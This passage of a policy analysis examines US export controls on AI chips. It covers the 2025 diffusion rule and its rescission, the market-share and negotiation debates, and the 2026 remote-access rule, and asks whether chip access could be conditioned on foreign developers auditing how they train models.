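*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best answer. Chips such as the H100 already contain security features that companies use to protect their own data, including isolated areas for sensitive computations. A firmware update, which changes the software closest to the hardware, could adapt these features without a new chip design. A chip would find its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known landmarks. This would be accurate to within tens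 or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country. Regular cryptographic signatures could serve as the renewable permits that Belfield and Burga describe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim only that smugglers would end up with fewer working chips, not that the security would be perfect.

That answer works well for location, because a report that a chip is in Abu Dhabi reveals very little. It is weaker for the signatures, since a thief who stole the signing keys might be able to shut down data centers in many countries. Neither feature lets a seller check whether anyone audited Lab A's reward signals. To check that, a chip would have to examine the training itself, which Ball warns against. A training requirement would therefore probably need human auditors, with the hardware confirming only that the chips are where they should be.

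Ball does support at least one bargain of this kind, a proposal to relax federal permitting for large American data centers if their owners meet strict cybersecurity requirements. He calls it "eminently achievable". It also makes access conditional, but with permits instead of chips, and an inspector can check compliance by visiting the data center.

### Influence through market share

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has the opposite worry to Amodei. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview in December 2026, he argued that restrictions give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, "a protected home market" where it can grow, develop its own standards and then expand abroad. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he added, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*.

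Huang has an obvious interest in the outcome. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) records his complaint in 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed" to American industry. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller argues that AI laboratories that support controls have a commercial motive too, because they want protection from competition. Huang also accepts limits on sales. He says that national security must set the boundaries and that Americans should get the best chips first.

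Several officials have made similar arguments, which AI Frontiers quotes and disputes. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote, "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the Global South. He warned that "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world" unless American technology was just as easy to buy. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, blamed Huawei's earlier success in 5G on America's failure to offer a package that other countries wanted to buy.

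Selling chips might produce influence because buyers come to depend on Nvidia's software. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* describes how the company gives developers free tools and training for CUDA, the proprietary software that programs use to run on its chips. Once a company has written its code for CUDA, moving to another supplier is slow and expensive. In the terms used for Lab A, this lowers the value of a developer's best alternative to American chips and so raises G, its gain from using them. In an interview that AsiaOne quotes, Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, saying that Nvidia wants to "hook" China, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over ..."

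Conditions could slowly undo this. Suppose, as before, that Lab A gains $1 billion from American chips and accepts audits that cost it $150 million. Some other buyers refuse and go to Huawei, which uses their money to improve its chips. If that raises the value of Lab A's alternative by $300 million a year, G falls to $700 million after one year and $400 million after two. Lab A still accepts the terms, so the policy looks like a success. After three years G is $100 million, which is less than the audits cost, and Lab A refuses.

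Mueller adds that controls on "chokepoints" cannot work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy. Ball gives this some support. He writes that within about two years, a policy of denying China a narrow range of products had grown to cover data centers and advanced models almost everywhere. A training condition might spread in the same way, as buyers looked for chips and cloud services just outside its scope.

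So the market-share camp believes that buyers can easily replace American chips, at least over time, and would rather lose them than comply with American conditions. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government, and that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. A buyer with two offers can ask both suppliers to drop their conditions.

It is unclear how much of this is due to conditions. Amodei has written that China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that American sales only help it in the meantime. China's government has behaved much as he describes, restricting purchases of H200s that Washington had licensed, according to AsiaOne. If Huawei would have improved Lab A's alternative by $250 million a year even without conditions, G would have fallen below the cost of the audits in the fourth year instead of the third.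 The seller would then lose a year of leverage in return for two years of audits, which may or may not be a fair exchange. If conditions account for most of Huawei's improvement, though, Huang has a much better case. This depends on how quickly Chinese suppliers can grow, and according to AI Frontiers in December 2025, they were still far from meeting demand at home.

The 5G comparison also has a flaw that matters for safety. AI Frontiers explains that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment has to run Huawei's software on it, while an AI chip will run anyone's model. Ball has acknowledged that the United States could build and even subsidize data centers abroad, only to find them running Chinese models. A large market share would therefore not, by itself, change how Lab A trains its models. Someone in Washington would have to threaten to withhold something Lab A depends on. Both that threat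 and Gave's "power over them" amount to conditional access.

The market-share argument is therefore much better as a warning against heavy or premature conditions than as a separate way to make training safer. Egan's report for CNAS, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), takes a position in between. She agrees that relying too much on restriction encourages rival supply chains, and that the leading supplier of compute will have leverage over the rules for its use. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supply other partners with somewhat less powerful systems under security safeguards. Lab A might get its chips under her plan, but probably not enough for a frontier training run.

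Renting may satisfy some of Huang's supporters as well as some of those who would refuse to sell. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column skeptical of the alarm over China, defends the earlier policy of letting Chinese developers use advanced chips in data centers outside China. The columnist thinks this policy drew business away from China's own chipmakers and may have let the United States see the data going in and out. The second claim is speculation about what American agencies could see, but such access would give the seller some chance of noticing a breach.

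### Rules that bind both sides

Critics who favor negotiation think that refusers and supporters of conditions will both provoke the race they fear. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and start an arms race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner raises the risk of a US–China conflict, possibly over Taiwan. Beijing has reacted roughly as these critics would expect, calling Amodei's plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

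Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supplies part of this camp's argument but doesn't belong to the camp. It argues that chips won't remain a chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls, developers find ways to do more with less compute, and success increasingly depends on how fast a country puts AI to use, for which smaller models are often enough. It also says Washington has changed its policy so often that even its allies cannot plan around it. But it recommends more controls, coordinated among allies, on compute, cloud access and what users can ask of advanced models, and it doesn't propose talks with China.

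China can also retaliate against the United States. It dominates the processing of critical minerals, and Mukherjee argues in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage* that each country knows a full use of its power would bring a devastating response. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because Beijing can restrict rare earths, and that American data centers rely on many Chinese components. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the United States would cut it off over a skipped audit, which undermines the premise that buyers believe the threat.

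A mutual agreement would carry a different penalty for cheating. Suppose the United States and China each require the same audits for as long as the other does. If inspectors caught China cheating, the United States would stop requiring audits, and American developers could move faster. Under a chip condition, the penalty shrinks as China makes more of its own chips, and reaches zero when it no longer needs American ones. Under a mutual agreement, the penalty lasts for as long as China cares how fast American developers move. This is the best reason to think negotiated rules would outlast imposed ones.

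Such an agreement still needs a way to detect cheating, and the United States would have to open its own laboratories to inspection, which a licence condition never requires. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the agreed limits, so that no human inspector would learn the rival's secrets. They also note that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, despite little trust on either side.

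Supporters of conditional access can reply that the other side needs a reason to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Chips could also serve as an inducement, but only while China was short of them, so a negotiator would want the mutual penalty in place before the shortage ended.

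An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Lab A in the Gulf either. The two governments would need some way to bring in developers elsewhere, and control over chips is the obvious one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guarded its advanced chips as it guards nuclear material, China might do the same.

Amodei and Salib disagree about when a rival would accept restraint. Amodei expects evenly matched countries to keep racing, while Salib expects a country that is behind to reject a deal that keeps it behind. If both are right, there may be only a short period when the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and China still expects fair terms from an agreement.

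### Where the positions part

These camps disagree least about legal authority, since all of them assume the United States can restrict chip exports. Their much bigger disagreement is about what would happen if it used that power to change how foreign developers train AI.

| Disputed point | What conditional access needs | The main challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal means | Export law can carry a training condition | Mueller: controls must keep spreading to work |
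| Buyers' acceptance | Developers prefer the terms to losing access | Huang: restrictions help Huawei win customers; Salib: China will reject permanent second place |
| Verification | Someone can detect a skipped or faked audit | AI Frontiers: sellers lose control after delivery; Ball: checks inside chips create a security weakness |
| Substitution | American chips stay hard to replace | Huang: restrictions strengthen Chinese suppliers; Chatham House: better algorithms reduce the need for chips |
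| Political will | Washington puts safer training ahead of sales and other aims | Krishnan: winning means market share; Mukherjee: using the leverage fully would invite retaliation |

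## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its validated data centers

The diffusion rule of January 2025 is the closest the United States has come to a general system for selling compute with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and data centers had until January 2026 to meet the main security standards.

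BIS justified the rule by citing what malicious people might do with advanced models, such as develop chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits where vetted companies ran the models securely. These are reasons for a government to care who holds the chips and the finished models, but much weaker reasons to ask how a developer supervised the training.

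### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for some buyers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists eighteen favored partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, France and Germany. A company needed no licence if it was both located and headquartered in one of these places. It only had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission and not to rent them to outsiders for training the largest models.

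BIS would normally refuse any application from a restricted country, or from a company headquartered in one, wherever the data center was located.

The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell in between. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and seventeen of the European Union's twenty-seven members. For each country, BIS would normally approve licences until the licensed chips reached the 2025 to 2027 cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further ones. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could get up to twice as many chips, though none had qualified when BIS published the rule.

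Exporters needed no licence to send any one buyer outside the restricted countries up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. This is the limit that Burga wanted to cut to 200. It applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries. But chips bought without a licence did not count toward the country's cap. Fifty separate companies in one country could therefore have bought 85,000 H100s a year, well above the cap, without any of them having a cluster large enough for frontier training.

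### The control on model weights

The rule also added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the control list. Sending such weights abroad, or transferring them to another company in the same foreign country, generally required a licence. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the favored group. A company from the group could keep its weights in a data center elsewhere, as long as the country was not restricted and the data center met the rule's main security standards.

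The threshold of 10^26 operations could rise over time, because the control exempted any model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the control would start there. This made sense for a rule about theft and misuse, because there is little point in guarding weights that are no better than what anyone can download. It would be a poor threshold for a training requirement, because a developer still needs to supervise its own model even if somebody else has published a good one.

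The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid asking BIS for permission by releasing its model to everyone, including people in restricted countries. This gave developers a reason to publish their models, which is an odd incentive for a security rule to create.

### From one approval per shipment to one per company

The caps would have stopped even friendly companies from building large data centers in most of the world. BIS addressed this through its validated end-user program, which lets exporters ship to pre-approved buyers without a separate licence for each shipment. The program already covered companies in China and India, and BIS extended it to data centers in October 2024. The diffusion rule then split the data-center version in two.

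| | Universal authorization | National authorization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen partners | Companies headquartered anywhere except the restricted countries |
| What one approval covered | Data centers in any country except the restricted ones | Data centers in one country |
| How much the company could install | No more than 25% of its advanced-chip capacity outside the favored group, and no more than 7% in any one country there; American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States | About 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027 |
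| Terms BIS could add when it approved the company | None beyond those in the rule | Others, depending on the risks of the location |

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have used a universal authorization to put 250,000 of them outside the favored group, including up to 70,000 in the Emirates. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the Emirates' entire cap for ordinary licences, but validated data centers did not count toward the cap. The rule favored American cloud companies over local ones because they needed only one approval for the whole world, and BIS aimed to decide on it within 30 days.

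A company from outside the favored group could get a national authorization only if its government had an arrangement with the U.S. government. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's authorization.

### What a validated company had to promise

The terms ran to nineteen numbered paragraphs, and most of them concerned ownership, security and reporting.

A validated company could not have ties to the armed forces or military intelligence of countries of concern, including through joint research. It had to follow American limits on investing in China's technology sector, even if it was not American. It also had to report investors from restricted countries unless their stake was below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. The condition most relevant to leverage required the company to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment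 from companies based in the restricted countries, so a buyer could not keep some Huawei processors running as a fallback. In the earlier test, this condition lowers U, the value of the buyer's best alternative, while the buyer obeys it.

Under the rule's security terms, an accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the data center met the standard the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. The rooms holding the servers could have no windows, and the building needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights of the largest models had to be stored on machines that no other organization used. Any connection fast enough to copy the weights out in six months or less had to be narrowly limited to a defined purpose, such as answering users' questions.

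The company had to tell BIS twice a year how many chips it had at each facility. Holders of a national authorization also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. Every validated company had to keep its records for five years and let BIS inspect them on site. It also had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

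Only three of the nineteen paragraphs mention training. Under paragraph 7, a validated company needed BIS's permission to train a model large enough to fall under the weights control if the training took place outside the favored group of countries or the customer was headquartered outside it. Paragraph 14 required the company to protect secret training techniques from theft. Paragraph 15 required it to log how people used its systems, including the tools for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

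None of these conditions governed how a developer trained a model. Paragraph 7 limited where a developer could train and for whom, which restricted an input to training. The logs came slightly closer, since they would have shown an auditor that a fine-tuning job had taken place and who ordered it, but they probably wouldn't have shown whether anyone had checked the reward signals. No paragraph required tests during training, a record of how the developer scored the model's answers, or any method of supervision, so a company could have met every condition while training its models carelessly.

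Paragraph 7 also exempted fine-tuning that used no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would have been 10^26, equal to the threshold for the whole control. Fine-tuning includes the reinforcement learning that scalable oversight is meant to improve, so paragraph 7, the only one that dealt directly with training, exempted much of the stage that a safety auditor would most want to see.

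### Lab A under the diffusion rule

Lab A, in the Gulf, wanted 20,000 H100s, or about 320 million TPP. The exception for small orders would not have helped, because at 1,700 chips a year the lab would have needed almost twelve years to get them all.

An ordinary licence was possible, but it would have used up two-fifths of the cap for Lab A's country, and BIS would have refused it if other buyers had filled the cap first. The supplier would also have needed a purchase order before applying, and the licence would generally have lasted only a year.

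A national authorization would have suited Lab A better, since the chips would have fit within the limit of about 40,000 from the first quarter of 2025. Lab A's government would have had to reach an arrangement with the US government. Lab A would then have had to remove any advanced Chinese hardware, vet its staff and investors, bring in the outside assessor and start sending reports to BIS.

Paragraph 7 would still have barred Lab A from using the cluster for a training run above 10^26 operations without further permission, even though its 20,000 H100s were enough for one. Lab A could have stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, or fine-tuned a larger model within the 25 percent allowance. It might also have argued that a model it meant to publish was exempt, though it's unclear from the text how that exemption would apply to a model still in training.

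Renting computing power would not have helped Lab A much. A validated American cloud company in the Gulf was under the same ban on training large models for outsiders, and a French company had promised in its certificate not to train them. A cloud company in the United States could have trained the model, but it was supposed to ask whether Lab A meant to take the model back to its own country. If so, BIS would normally have refused to license the export of the weights.

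The ordinary licence had the fewest restrictions on training, because paragraph 7 applied only to validated companies. BIS could still have written paragraph 7's ban into the licence. Even without that ban, Lab A would have needed another licence to give the finished weights to anyone else, and BIS would normally have refused it.

The rule offered Lab A access to the chips for most uses on demanding but achievable conditions, but it came much closer to refusing access for frontier training.

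### How BIS could have added a training condition

BIS could most easily have started with the ban in paragraph 7, because it applied "without authorization from BIS". The rule didn't specify what BIS would require for authorization. BIS could have offered to permit Lab A a run above 10^26 operations if an auditor checked the reward signals and Lab A kept the records. Lab A would then have gained something it could not otherwise have, whereas a new condition on chips it already expected to receive would have only added a burden.

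BIS could also set extra terms for each national authorization. It was supposed to base these on the national security and foreign policy risks of the location, so Lab A could have objected that the quality of its reward signals had nothing to do with being in Abu Dhabi. An arrangement between the two governments would have avoided that objection, since Washington could have asked for almost anything in it.

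American cloud companies would have been harder to bind, because the rule barred BIS from placing any other requirements on a company when granting a universal authorization. BIS would have had to amend the rule. Developers in France, Britain or South Korea would have been harder still to bind, because they needed no authorization and their one certificate involved no inspections. These countries are probably among the most likely places outside China for a serious competitor to American laboratories to appear. A condition attached only to national authorizations would have subjected Lab A to audits but not developers in these countries, so it would have done little to equalize the burden of supervision.

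The rule already provided much of what enforcing a training condition would require: site visits, five-year records, annual outside assessments, and loss of validated status in one country or everywhere. The rising allowance made that last penalty heavier. A company that filled its national allowance in early 2026 would have had about 120,000 H100s, with room for another 200,000 by 2027, so losing its status would have denied it more chips than it already had. The threat of losing future supply partly makes up for a seller's inability to take back delivered chips, although it would not have worked on Lab A, which wanted only 20,000.

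The rule had no standard for the auditor to use in judging whether a developer had supervised its training well. The annual assessors worked from a published catalog of several hundred security controls, backed by decades of practice, but nothing comparable existed for the supervision of training.

### The decision not to enforce it

No company ever had to keep these promises, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as quoted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

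*BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the department's three main reasons for rescinding the rule: it put unnecessary burdens on industry, stifled American innovation, and damaged relations with countries given "second-tier" status. Nvidia and AMD had also argued that the limits could push some countries to buy from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. A week before the rescission, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule sent "a message to 120 nations" that they could not count on American supply.

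The timing also suited American sales, as President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* notes that Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with Saudi Arabia within hours, and that the administration planned to negotiate access country by country instead of setting caps.

BIS promised a replacement but didn't have one ready, and this drew the sharpest criticism. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, compares the agency to a man who throws out a working toaster before buying another. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but for the next eighteen months they could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. On the day it promised a replacement, BIS did issue guidance on spotting diverted chips,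 but the guidance included no caps or inspections.

In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Commerce Department's press release announcing that it would not enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule. The department replied that it had only explained how it would use its discretion. In May 2026 the GAO disagreed, finding that a blanket decision not to enforce changed companies' rights and obligations and that the department should have submitted it to Congress first. The GAO also found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect because nobody had repealed it.

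After the decision, the rule stayed on the books, but BIS was still not enforcing it in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). A foreign company planning a data center could read nineteen paragraphs of conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations but could not know whether those conditions, or any like them, would ever apply.

### The replacement that charged allies too

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a replacement rule for review, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), its stated aim was to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and provide a more streamlined system.

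The draft sorted orders by size rather than countries by group. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes three levels, measured in Nvidia's GB300, a chip at least twice as fast as the H100. Orders of up to 1,000 would get quick approval. Buyers for medium-sized installations would need clearance before anyone applied for a licence, and would have to disclose how they used their equipment and admit American inspectors. Governments would have to negotiate directly if one organization was to own 200,000 or more of the chips in one country.

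In *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, Freifeld (2026) reports, based on a document seen by Reuters, that the draft considered requiring either investment in American data centers or security guarantees for these largest orders. Tom's Hardware describes both as part of the package. If buyers had to invest as much in American data centers as they spent at home, as in the licences already granted to Gulf buyers, their costs would have roughly doubled.

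Lab A would have fallen in the middle tier because its 20,000 H100s are equivalent to fewer than 10,000 GB300s. It would have faced disclosure and inspections but no demand for investment. Inspectors could in principle also ask to see training records, but the published accounts of the draft don't mention such a request or anything else about how a buyer trains its models.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, fifteen days after sending it, and gave no reason. A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to reconcile national security with American dominance of the AI market. A week earlier, the department had called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". According to Freifeld, people familiar with the new draft thought it also seemed quite burdensome.

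### The formal end

BIS repealed the diffusion rule through the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the caps, the universal and national authorizations and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restored the licence requirements for advanced chips for the groups of countries that had needed licences before 2025.

The new system is stricter than the old in one respect. WilmerHale point out that the new threshold for remote access, 12 million TPP, is less than half of what the diffusion rule let exporters ship without a licence as a small order. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts remote use by particular customers and the second counts deliveries to any eligible buyer. But BIS still uses thresholds, and it has gone back to naming countries that need special treatment.

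### What allies objected to

The diffusion rule is weak evidence about which conditions allies would tolerate, because no buyer ever had to either comply with it or turn down chips. The available evidence is a record of complaints, mostly from governments and companies that wanted the rule changed and had no reason to mention the parts they could accept.

Those complaints were mainly about how many chips countries could buy and which tier they were in. The European Commission said that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, and that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Its spokesman said "We cooperate closely" and described Europe as "not a security risk", according to ABC News. The Commission objected on behalf of all EU members, although ten of them were in the favored group and could have bought freely. Smith's complaint was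 about whether customers could rely on American supply. In those statements, neither the Commission nor Smith objected to annual assessments, chip counts or inspections.

A training condition could avoid ranking countries if it applied to every developer above a certain size, in every country. If American developers faced no equivalent duty, the condition would create a second tier again and be hard to defend abroad. The Commission was responding to a rule about caps, so it probably did not mean "without limitations" literally, but if it did, it would object to a universal condition too.

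The 2026 draft does not show that conditions fail even when they apply to everyone, because no ally ever had to respond to it. The administration dropped it within about two weeks, apparently because its own officials disagreed. The condition that drew the most attention was a demand for money, and Gulf buyers had reportedly already accepted such a demand in return for chips, at a cost far above that of the audits imagined for Lab A.

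Both the rule and the draft failed in Washington before they could be tested abroad. American chipmakers and cloud companies opposed the rule, and officials could not agree on the draft. The diffusion rule went from publication to non-enforcement in four months, so a foreign developer watching this would have learned that the safest response to American conditions was to wait. That matters more for a training condition than for most others. A laboratory can put up a fence in a few weeks, but it would have to hire specialists and change its methods to supervise training differently, and it has little reason to start if it expects the requirement to disappear.

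## Know-your-customer rules and the 2026 control on remote access

BIS first advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software that foreign customers could use on an American server but could not download.

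Both opinions came at least eight years before BIS controlled AI chips. Once those controls began in October 2022, the opinions meant that Lab B could rent the 20,000 H100s that it could not lawfully buy. Early proposals to address this mostly left renting legal and focused on identifying the customers.

### Finding out who the customer is

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require compute providers to check their customers, much as banks do. Providers would identify large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. These duties would start at an amount of compute that only frontier developers need, and the government would adjust that threshold as the technology changed.

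Egan and Heim argue that renting out chips allows finer control than selling them because the provider can limit or suspend access at any time. This is also why Lab A was easier to hold to its terms under a lease. They also want other governments to adopt matching schemes. Otherwise, a customer who didn't want to answer the questions could rent from a provider in a country that didn't require them.

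Under the scheme, a government would learn who was about to train a very large model. Any rules about how to train the model would have to come separately, but the government would know which developers to apply them to.

The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024, in a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days. The report would have covered the training run's estimated number of operations and expected dates, how the model's weights were protected, and some information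 on training practices.

The last item, on "training practices," is the closest any of these cloud rules has come to requiring information about how a foreign developer trains its models. It still fell short, because the draft barely explained the term and would not have required the customer to change any of those practices. Commerce could also have banned certain foreign customers or put conditions on their accounts, but only in response to malicious cyber activity.

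The reports would also have missed Lab A. The executive order behind them provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Lab A's 20,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second at the precision assumed earlier, a fifth of that speed. The lab could have passed 10^26 operations by renting them for five months, but the cluster would still have been too slow to require a report.

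Commerce took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports on 20 January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still have finalized that part of the rule, but it appears not to have done so.

### A licence that depends on who rents the chips

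BIS took a different approach in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

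The main control is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center abroad if the exporter knows that the data center gives or will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centers in countries under an arms embargo. A data center that rents to Lab B needs licensed chips whether it is in Oslo or Kuala Lumpur.

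BIS adds up the capacity that all such customers receive at a site. Three Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. The link can be digital as well as physical, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading Lab B's cluster over three buildings.

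The outcome is less clear if Lab B itself rents 700 H100s from each of 29 unrelated operators and tries to train one model across all of them over the internet. The sites would arguably be working as one, but the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and no operator or chip supplier would necessarily know about the other sites. Training this way is slow and difficult, which is probably a greater obstacle than the definition.

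The rule also applies to chips already delivered. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases them all to Lab B. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale, this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and American cloud companies are not exempt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer about the requirement in writing.

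The 2026 control gives BIS some of the leverage it lacked over chips that have already been delivered. BIS still cannot switch off the Norwegian operator's chips, but the operator would now break American law by renting them to Lab B without permission. It probably wants to buy more chips, so it has a reason to comply.

A data center can provide any amount of computing capacity for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. This exemption makes sense if the concern is frontier models, since a shopping site's suggestions don't raise that concern. But the same chips can run either kind of system, so the exemption depends on someone noticing if a customer switches.

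### What suppliers have to find out

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Even so, a chip supplier could once have protected itself by not asking who rented the chips, but the new rule makes that risky.

If a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway, BIS expects it to obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center says its customer list is confidential, or doesn't know who owns one of its customers, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships. According to the National Law Review, the ownership check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

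BIS can therefore get information from a Norwegian company it doesn't supervise by threatening the company's supply of chips. Egan and Heim wanted governments to agree on matching schemes, which could take years. BIS has instead used the supply chain to impose one such scheme abroad in a few days, though it covers only ownership.

Lab B also cannot avoid the rule by hiring a contractor from an unrestricted country. Holland & Knight reports that BIS applies the rule to customers that train models for companies from restricted countries, take part in such training, or provide models to those companies. A supplier that has reason to know of such an arrangement must treat the computing as if the restricted company were renting it. Suppliers may therefore have to look beyond a customer's ownership and ask what its own customers are doing.

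The word "provide" could be read very broadly. If a French developer trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s and sells it to a bank in Shanghai, the developer's training cluster might need a licence. It is unclear whether the same applies if the bank only uses the model over the internet. A broad reading would affect many developers who have never thought of themselves as working for China, so companies will probably ask BIS for guidance on this point.

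BIS could apply the same presumption to a training condition by treating a laboratory that declined to show its audit records as one that had skipped the audits. The laboratory would then bear the burden of proof. This would address refusals to share records but not false records, because detecting those depends on what a provider or auditor can observe of a training run.

### What 12 million TPP can train

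By National Law Review's count, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The threshold is equivalent to 223 of the newer B300s, so four racks of Nvidia's GB300 servers, at 72 chips per rack, exceed it.

Dividing TPP by the number of bits in each operation gives the speed in trillions of operations per second. At the 16-bit precision common in training, 12 million TPP is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, as assumed for Labs A and B, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations per second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time it performs

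3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A cluster at the threshold would do about a ninth of that in 90 days. Using 8-bit operations could double the cluster's total without changing the TPP, but that would still be less than a quarter of what GPT-4 took.

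The threshold limits how fast Lab B can compute but not how much it computes in total, so a developer can stay under the threshold and train for longer. BIS had a practical reason to limit speed, because a supplier knows how many chips it is shipping but can't know how long someone will train on them.

| Training run | Time needed on a 16-bit cluster at the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.3 × 10^24 operations | 90 days |
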